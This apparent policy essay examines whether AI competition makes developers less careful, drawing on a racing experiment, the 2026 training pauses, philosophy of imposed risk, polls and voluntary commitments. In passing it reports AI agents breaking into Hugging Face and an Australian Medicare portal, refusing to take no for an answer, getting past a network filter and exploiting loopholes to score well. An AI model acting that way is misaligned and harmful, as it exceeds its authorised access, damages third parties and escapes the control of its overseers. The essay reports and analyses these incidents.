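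The grades don't measure competitive pressure either. The three developers closest to each other at the front have the three highest grades, which, if anything, counts against the argument that racing makes developers less careful. But those companies are also rich and have large safety teams, which may hide any effect of the race.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and that some made pausing depend on what competitors do. A company's own statement that its caution depends on its rivals is stronger evidence of competition's effect than an outsider's guess, although competition is also a convenient excuse.

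### An experiment with a race

An experiment could show what a developer would have done without rivals, which company records can't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe move took a player forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half.

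An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 if the rival played Safe and 2 if the rival played Unsafe, while a Safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

Playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. Someone who always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and someone who did so half the time faced half that risk. The setback could only hit a player who won or tied. Under these rules, a player's expected payoffs in a nine-round race are as follows.

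| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

If a player's rival always plays Unsafe, the player scores higher by also playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe, even at a maximum risk of 90 percent. But at that risk, two Unsafe players get 6.8 points each, compared with the 59 they would get if both played Safe.

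Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. But people played Unsafe about as often at both risk levels, and their answers in a separate gambling task did not significantly predict how they played in the race.

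The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people played Unsafe more often just after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had last played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe move would therefore have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

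People who were behind also tended to play Unsafe more, but this result is only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The result is also for players whose last move was Safe. Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead did not make another Unsafe move less likely.

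Fernández Domingos and Han think that people feared falling behind. The rules may also explain their choices, because a loser couldn't suffer the setback. A player with little hope of catching up could therefore collect the higher payment for Unsafe moves at almost no risk. Some real companies close to bankruptcy might similarly have little left to lose, but Google is not in that position.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Even if confirmed, the patterns would not show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in the original experiment had a rival. The researchers could compare people who were ahead with people who were behind, but they had no group working alone to compare with those in a race.

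The experiment also can't show whether players would have endangered third parties, because an unlucky player lost only their own points. People might be more careful with a stranger's money than with their own, or less careful because they would not bear the loss. A better test would have some participants play alone and take the lost points from a bystander.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the claim that competition makes developers less careful is that developers have stopped work on their most valuable models while their rivals carried on. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces Anthropic's measures. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports a further pause. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters,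 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal) reports that OpenAI cancelled a release.

| When | What the developer held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
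| September | OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past a network filter |
| September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests |

The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident.

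These decisions refute the strongest version of the racing claim, that competition prevents any developer from stopping unless the others do. The institute noted in July that every company calling for a pause wanted its rivals to stop at the same time. A few weeks later, OpenAI stopped some of its training without its rivals doing the same.

Developers that take precautions may still take less care than they would without rivals. Suppose a developer would pause for ten weeks after a break-in if it had no rivals, but pauses for only two because it is in a race. The pause is a real precaution, but competition has shortened it by eight weeks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it would have waited if it had been years ahead.

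We would also expect a self-interested company to pause after an incident. Before the break-in, most of the possible harm would fall on strangers. Afterwards, a second break-in would look like negligence, and the company could expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. In Choi and colleagues' model of two firms deciding whether to test, a firm waits when waiting protects it from paying for harm. A self-interested company could therefore have taken too much risk in June even if it paused in August.

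But another possible reason the developers didn't pause earlier is that they didn't know what their models were doing. The break-ins by Anthropic's models dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic learned of them only then, the delay was a failure of monitoring. Competition might explain why the monitoring was poor, or the problem might have been new and difficult.

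The shelved release is harder to explain as a reaction to harm, because OpenAI cancelled it after its own tests went badly, with no public accident involving that model. It is the best single case against the view that commercial pressure always overrides caution. But OpenAI may not have sacrificed much. Zvi records in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra was out less than two months after the news of the cancellation. OpenAI may have fixed the fault in that time, and a delay of weeks can still matter in a close race, but the case doesn't show that a developer would accept a delay of a year.

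Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run looks more like precaution because it came months after the break-ins, though the break-ins may still have been affecting the company. If developers keep making such decisions when nothing has recently gone wrong, the claim that competition makes them less careful will look weaker.

The American government prompted some of the developers' apparent restraint in 2026. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government asked for time to assess it. The government had also made Anthropic restrict two of its models.

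The evidence since October is mixed. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has let evaluators work inside the company, at least in some form, but has also dismissed three safety researchers without what he considers a good explanation. Neither is much evidence of how much safety work OpenAI does overall. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It will soon be even harder, therefore, to judge what developers would do unprompted.

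### Whether outsiders are in more danger

Hours of testing are an unreliable guide to the danger that third parties face. Anthropic's outside cybersecurity evaluations had let its models into other people's systems, so when it halted them, outsiders were probably safer for a while even though it was doing less testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios quotes him among evaluators who want outside testing to start during training.

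AI can also become more dangerous without developers becoming less careful, because the models can do more. A developer that misses one serious flaw in ten will do little harm if its model can only write essays, but the same error rate could be disastrous if the model can break into computer networks. The break-ins of 2026 show that third parties face a danger that earlier models, which were far worse at hacking, hardly posed. They don't show how much of that danger comes from carelessness. A race could also add to the danger by bringing capable models sooner, even if every developer tested each model as thoroughly as it would without competitors.

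Competing developers' models differ widely in how often they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task, which suggests that competition doesn't force a developer to accept a high rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

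But a low rate also helps win customers, as does resistance to hidden instructions that hijack a model, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Those safeguards mostly protect people who aren't customers, so one would expect a race to damage them most. Gray Swan's figures come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether those safeguards were stronger when the race was less close.

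## Do people have a claim against risks they did not agree to?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website while looking for figures on public medical spending. OpenAI was training and evaluating its models at the time, and nobody in Australia knew that the website had become part of that work. If a developer may expose outsiders to such risks without asking them, those outsiders have no complaint of their own when a race adds to the risks. Supporters of minimum safety requirements could still cite the total harm a race might do, but they couldn't say that developers owe anyone outside the race a certain level of care.

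### What the outsiders had agreed to

Services Australia runs the website, which holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. By opening the site to the public, the agency agreed to let researchers and others look up totals, but not to let them read its internal files. The site refused the agent some information, and the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

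The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held none and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Australian officials couldn't respond until they knew about the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found the email the following afternoon, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

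Marles also said at first that OpenAI's models had used three other Australian sites in an "entirely normal" way. Four days later, OpenAI listed the same three as sites its models had entered without authorisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). Outsiders may therefore depend on the developer even to learn what happened to them. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

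Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were, and its chief executive later said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Quartz (2026) reported that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

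By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its models, such as getting past a security control or disrupting a service. A notice does not mean a model saw private data. Some of the organisations are governments, universities and public agencies, partly because models doing research tend to look for authoritative sources, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Publishing reliable information had made these organisations more likely targets.

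*Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an essay in the *Cato Journal*, raises the problem of telling when one person has imposed a risk on another and when the other has accepted it. People who run websites know that somebody may attack them, but knowing about a danger doesn't mean accepting it. Someone who walks through a park where muggers operate hasn't agreed to be mugged. Hugging Face comes closest to having accepted the risk, because it makes its money from AI and gains when models improve. But although it agreed to host other people's models, it did not agree to let them break in.

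Breaking into a computer system is a wrong even if the intruder takes nothing. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws do little for people the agents might have reached but didn't. Every organisation with a website ran some risk while the agents were loose, and if a future model could help someone start an epidemic, everyone would be at risk. It is less obvious that these people have a complaint if nothing happens to them.

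### Risk without harm

In her essay "Imposing Risks" (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She thinks she was allowed to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. One objection is that these claims can't both be true, because she caused the death by turning on the stove.

A developer's test may be like the stove example. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. If Thomson is right, OpenAI may have been entitled to start the agent's task and may still have wronged Services Australia. This conclusion helps settle who owes an apology, but it comes too late to help someone decide whether to run the test, or to help a legislator decide which tests to allow.

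John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks the evidence available beforehand should settle the matter, and that people must take reasonable care to find out what their actions might cause. He rejects Thomson's view that the actual facts settle it, according to a review of his book in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He also rejects the idea that a person's own beliefs settle it, because someone who never checked would then owe others less than someone who did. If his view is applied to AI, developers owe it to outsiders to test their systems, and a company that did not look for a dangerous ability can't excuse itself by saying it knew of none.

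Oberdiek also explains why a risk might wrong a person whom it never hurts. If someone buries a mine on one side of a footpath and a walker happens to pass on the other, she is unharmed, but someone else has made one of her possible routes unsafe without her agreement. The explanation suits large risks best. Thomson's stove also makes the neighbour's flat slightly less safe, but nobody thinks she needs the neighbour's permission to use it.

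### Permission from everybody

The simplest rule, that nobody may put others at risk without their consent, would forbid driving, because a driver can't ask every pedestrian on the route. It would also forbid lighting a stove in a block of flats or going to work while coming down with a cold. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

A rule that requires everyone's consent is unworkable for risks that reach the whole world. Even if each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

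Any sensible account has to distinguish risks that need consent from those that don't, but philosophers disagree about how to do this. David McCarthy begins *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* by observing that both kinds exist, and that someone who imposes a risk must at least sometimes compensate a person who suffers the harm.

One possibility is that a risk below some threshold, say one in a million, needs no permission. Robert Nozick considered this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights and a minimal state. He asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk no longer violates them, and he thought that a theory of natural rights had trouble justifying any particular threshold.

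Small risks also add up. If each of five developers imposes a 0.2 percent annual chance of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is nearly 5 percent. A threshold applied to one developer for one year would not measure this combined risk.

Nozick then argued that paying for the harm does not entitle people to take any risk they like. One reason is that nobody can compensate a dead victim. Another is that if the law let anyone break a person's arm for a fair price, people would live in fear, and those who never broke an arm would pay nothing for that fear. A society may therefore forbid some risky acts and allow others with compensation.

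But Nozick also thought that people who prohibit a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. It may be too dangerous for someone with epilepsy to drive, but driving is an ordinary activity and losing it is a serious disadvantage. Those who forbid it for their own safety should make up for that disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on other people.

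The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same comparison in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He says AI companies are telling everyone that human life may well end if they succeed, which he calls "comparable to playing Russian roulette". The comparison fits if the danger is that high and the companies can't lower it. But a safety floor would let a company train its models if it took certain precautions. That is closer to requiring drivers to have their brakes inspected, and few people think we owe drivers compensation for that.

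### Fair exchanges of risk

In "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher sorted risks by whether people impose them on each other equally. Two pilots flying near the same airport endanger each other about equally. A pilot flying over a house endangers the family inside, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. Fletcher called the risk to the family non-reciprocal, and argued that people harmed by such risks have a right to compensation even if whoever imposed the risk was careful.

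This allows ordinary driving, since most drivers put each other at similar risk. It also distinguishes competing AI developers from outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic endanger each other's business roughly equally, but Services Australia does not put OpenAI at similar risk, because it has no uncontrolled AI agents in OpenAI's network.

However, Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident, and he did not want to stop planes from flying. His principle gives outsiders a strong claim to compensation but doesn't settle how much care they can demand in advance. It also has to be extended somewhat to cover pedestrians, who face far more danger from cars than they cause.

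Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has a better answer for the pedestrian. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, which stronger considerations can override. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from traffic through ambulances, deliveries and visits from friends.

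Hansson's condition is stricter than a comparison of total harms and benefits. If a factory makes a city rich but poisons one street, the total benefits may outweigh the harms, but the people on that street can fairly object unless the arrangement also works to their advantage. Whether it does depends partly on the rules. Drivers may pass close to strangers because, among other things, the law makes them take a test, carry insurance and stop at red lights. Without those rules, pedestrians would have much less reason to accept the traffic. If Hansson is right, mandatory minimum safety requirements could help make it fair for AI developers to put strangers at risk.

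Contractualists start from what people can justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. He tests a principle by comparing individual people's objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives. For principles about risk, the result depends heavily on whether one compares these objections before or after learning who gets hurt.

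Johann Frick shows the difference in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) with a choice between two vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of the vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

If everyone gets the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and each of them has a far stronger objection than any child would have to a paralysed leg. But before anyone knows which children will die, a loving parent could choose the second vaccine for each child. Frick argues that we should judge the choice from this earlier point, because we can then justify it to each child by that child's own prospects.

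Judging a risk beforehand solves the paralysis problem, as long as everyone's prospects are better with the risk than without it. The problem is harder if we judge afterwards, because somebody will die on the roads and that person's objection seems to outweigh everybody else's convenience. In 1998, Scanlon did not think an objection became weaker because the harm was unlikely, and he relied instead on reasonable precautions. People can demand that others take care, but a principle requiring more than reasonable care would leave everyone too little freedom.

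The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the vaccine, but to similar ones about a developer that skips a cheap and useful test. Outsiders have better prospects beforehand if the developer runs the test, and after a disaster the victims can point to a precaution that would have cost the developer little.

### A one percent risk for eight billion people

If an AI project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, each of 8 billion people faces a 1 percent risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. The table compares this case with a lottery and with road traffic. The road figures use the World Health Organization's estimate of 1.19 million deaths in 2021, or about 15 per 100,000 people.

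| | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI project with a 1% chance of killing everyone | 1% | 80 million | 99% |
| A lottery that is certain to kill one person in 100 | 1% | 80 million | 0% |
| A year of road traffic worldwide | 0.015% | 1.2 million | Practically 0% |

The AI project imposes at once about as much risk as an average person faces in 67 years on the roads. Nobody asks people's permission to expose them to traffic either, but they benefit from it throughout those years and can reduce their own danger by driving slowly or living on a quiet street. An outsider has no similar way to limit the risk from a model on the other side of the world.

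If only each person's prospects matter, the AI project and the lottery are equally bad. If we judge after the outcome, the lottery looks worse, because it is certain to leave 80 million people with a decisive objection, while the AI project will probably leave none. It is hard to believe that this makes the project more acceptable. If the project goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake, and later generations, who cannot be asked for their consent, will never exist.

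The 1 percent is only an illustration. AP reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, which may include outcomes other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for all 24, and above 10 percent for five, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The study acknowledges that biases may inflate these figures. It also notes that under many frameworks for governing risk, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and would probably require precautions.

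The added risk from racing matters most for a safety floor. Suppose racing raises the chance that everyone dies from 1 to 1.5 percent. The extra half a percentage point means 40 million more expected deaths, and gives each person as much added risk as 33 years of road traffic. A developer can't justify that added risk by citing AI's benefits to humanity if a slower project would have delivered nearly all of them.

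### Substitutes for consent

A developer might say that people *would* agree to the added risk if they understood it. Surgeons rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they can't ask, but they have to ask a patient who is awake.

People who understood the risk would also disagree about it. For someone with 40 years left to live, an extra 0.5 percent chance of death takes away about ten weeks of life on average. For someone with one year left, it takes away less than two days, and an earlier cure might save them. A developer can't speak for both people, because the first could reasonably refuse a risk that the second would badly want to take.

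Shared benefits are a better reason for imposing risks without consent, because outsiders do gain from AI and Hansson's condition takes those gains into account. But the gains count only if they come from the added risk. For example, pedestrians benefit from takeaway delivery, but that doesn't entitle delivery riders to jump red lights.

Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose AI will bring an ordinary outsider benefits worth $1,000 a year, and skipping a set of tests brings those benefits six weeks sooner. The outsider gains about $115. If that person would want at least $100 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would want at least $5,000 to accept an extra 0.5 percent chance.

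The developer could offer to compensate the people it puts at risk. McCarthy argues in his thesis, *Morality and Risk*, that many risks are permissible as long as the person who imposes them compensates the people who bear them. An important form of compensation is a promise to pay those who suffer the harm, which is the form courts usually use. Such a promise is worthless for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

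Paying people in advance would avoid that difficulty, but paying $5,000 to each of 8 billion people would cost $40 trillion. For a one-in-a-million risk, the same rate would mean paying each person $1, or $8 billion in total, which a rich developer might be able to pay. Compensation therefore works as a substitute for consent when the risk is already very low, so a developer would first have to make its model that safe.

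### Whether a government can agree for everyone

Pedestrians don't consent to the risk from each car, but they can vote for the legislature that makes the traffic laws. This kind of authorisation looks like the most promising substitute for individual consent. Unlike individual consent, it binds people who voted the other way, so a single objector can't block every risky activity.

Frontier developers have little legislative approval for the risks they impose on outsiders. The September accord between the White House and six technology companies is voluntary, and AP reported in December that Congress had not agreed on the main ideas for a law. A legislature that hasn't decided about a risk hasn't approved it, even if no law forbids companies from imposing it. Australia's government has decided to set up an AI regulator with power to impose penalties, and plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

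Even a clear decision would have limits. Nozick held that individuals have rights that no group may violate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights constrain political institutions as well as private people. On this view, neither a majority nor a private company could authorise Russian roulette with the minority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related conclusion through international law, treating the right to life as a ground for a state's duty to regulate AI. It adds that human rights law permits the use of AI and may even favour it, for example against outbreaks of disease.

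A more practical difficulty is that risks cross borders. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so if Congress approved a 1 percent risk to everyone, it would be deciding for the other 96 percent, who can't vote its members out. Services Australia's experience was a small example of a risk that crossed a border without a public decision in either country.

### What the polls can show

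In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 American adults about AI, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 respondents thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

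In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same majority, with 63 percent saying AI was advancing "too quickly". Another 16 percent chose "not sure", so the majority doesn't seem to come from pushing undecided people into an answer.

Wording matters more when a poll describes a trade-off. When voters had to choose in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which didn't make people choose, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

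Pollsters can also influence answers through what they put before a question. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, lists a question about AI being used for biological weapons or blackmail just before one about whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe". Anyone who has just thought about biological weapons will find it harder to answer no. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) instead explains the issues at some length before it asks for a judgement. This gives people more information, though the researchers still have to choose what to explain.

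Answering a poll is not the same as consenting to a risk, however good the questions are. Even if 64 percent had called the pace "about right", they could not have accepted a risk on behalf of the other 36 percent, let alone on behalf of Australians. The respondents gave an opinion on AI in general. They were not told the risk from any particular model, and no developer had to stop if they disapproved.

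For the same reasons, the 64 percent who said "too fast" did not refuse permission for anything. Their answer is also more relevant to a limit on pace than to minimum safety requirements, since a person could want slower progress and have no view about safety tests. The polls are better evidence against the argument that the public must accept the risk because it hasn't objected. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

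The polls are less clear about who should decide. Fox News found voters split among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither main party on AI.

### "Somebody else would build it anyway"

Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told reporters that she didn't see why competition with China should come down to "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Developers can use the same justification about each other. If a rival would build an equally dangerous model next month, a developer that holds back seems to protect nobody.

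The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because the work will go ahead with or without him. Glover did not dismiss the excuse completely, but he thought people who use it often overlook the side effects of their actions, such as the example they set.

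In another of Glover's examples, 100 bandits steal lunch from 100 villagers, one each. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small to notice. A developer that adds only slightly to an industry-wide risk is in a similar position.

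The excuse also applies to only part of the risk. In the earlier example of two firms racing for a technology not worth winning, a rival's project already carried a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and a second firm's entry raised it to 35 percent. The second firm can truthfully say that the 30 percent would exist without it, but its entry added the other 5 points. Even if its entry added nothing, it would still choose how carefully to test its own model, and a rival's recklessness does not make those tests useless.

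People who did not agree to a risk may have a complaint against the AI developer that imposes it, even if a competitor would have imposed the same risk anyway. A burglar who robs a house that another gang would have robbed an hour later may leave the owner no worse off, but he still had no right to be there.

The excuse that rivals would skip a safety test anyway is weakest when the law requires the test. If every rival has to run it and complies, no developer can use that excuse. The excuse keeps some force when there are rivals the law does not reach.

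### A floor, a ban or a public decision

Missing consent can't by itself justify a safety floor, because it would equally justify a ban on driving. Outsiders can claim that a developer should take reasonable precautions and that the whole arrangement should be fair to them. A safety floor is the natural way to secure this. In the invented example, the tests would cost most outsiders $115 by delaying benefits, and would spare them a risk they would want $5,000 to accept. Nearly all of them have reason to want the tests, though someone whose life depends on an earlier cure does not.

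Supporters of a ban must also argue that the danger would remain too great even after every reasonable precaution. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Many people could reasonably reject building it, whatever its promised benefits, if the best available precautions still left a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, but they would have little reason to if those precautions reduced the chance to one in a billion. The case for a ban therefore depends on how large the remaining risk is, which nobody can yet measure well.

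That uncertainty makes it more important who decides. A developer that sets its own acceptable level of risk is choosing for strangers while collecting much of the gain, and competition gives it a reason to set that level high. The strongest conclusion from the lack of consent is that a public body should make this choice, using public evidence. That body might set demanding minimum requirements or weak ones. If Congress set them, Americans who thought them too weak could try to elect different members, but Australians could not, so more of their objection would remain.

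## Can voluntary commitments do the work?

Congress has not decided how much risk AI developers may impose on outsiders, but developers have made their own promises about that risk. A company can make a promise in an afternoon and revise it when the technology changes, while a statute may take years to pass. If promises made developers as careful as mandatory minimum requirements would, there would be little reason to impose the requirements.

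### What a promise can do in a race

Promises can help racing developers by letting each of them know what the others will do. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, if the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market, both firms may release untested systems only because each expects the other to. Believable promises from both to test solve this problem, because a firm that broke its promise would earn $440 million instead of the $450 million it would earn by testing.

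If the first firm to release keeps 65 percent, a firm that breaks the promise while its rival honors it earns $485 million. The promise then holds only if breaking it would cost the firm more than $35 million in lost trust.

The gain from breaking a promise can grow much faster than the loss of trust. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, would lose $200 million in customers and recruits if it broke a promise to test each model for eight weeks. With a modest model and no close rival, the eight weeks might cost it $20 million, so it runs the tests. Three years later, the same delay might let a rival take a market worth $1 billion, so Northgate skips the tests. The later model is more capable and probably more dangerous, so a developer is most likely to break its promise when outsiders most need the tests.

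Northgate could also revise its policy, explain that circumstances have changed, and lose less trust than if it had broken its word. In the two-team race, a leader's commitment to total safety made the follower more careful only because the leader couldn't take it back, whereas a developer can rewrite its own policy at any time.

A promise is also weak evidence that a developer is careful if a careless developer could make it just as easily. Letting outside inspectors publish whatever they find is stronger evidence, because a company with something to hide would be reluctant to allow it.

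Voluntary commitments do spread useful methods. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. A developer that has never tested a model for help with biological weapons can learn where to start from these documents, and a company is unlikely to lose customers by publishing one.

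Voluntary commitments can also lead to laws. In 2023 the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the companies' promises as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. President Biden issued the order, President Trump revoked it, and Congress has not passed the legislation. But California and the European Union have since turned some of the companies' practices into legal duties. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit those duties and says that its own framework still goes beyond them in places.

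### The 2023 promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on safety.

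Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

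The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
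| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which is also a good way to sell them. Fewer showed that they had kept promises with less commercial value. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored nothing and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17.)

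These scores measure only published evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would score zero. Such secrecy is often sensible. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they had less to protect or test.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's high score doesn't show that its promise changed anything, because it might have done the same things anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

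The White House made no arrangements to monitor the companies, so journalists had to notice that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report. The original commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a developer could have released a model just short of the frontier without testing it and without breaking them. The September version closed this gap for its signatories by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

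### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This resembles a performance floor, except that each company sets its own level and can raise it later.

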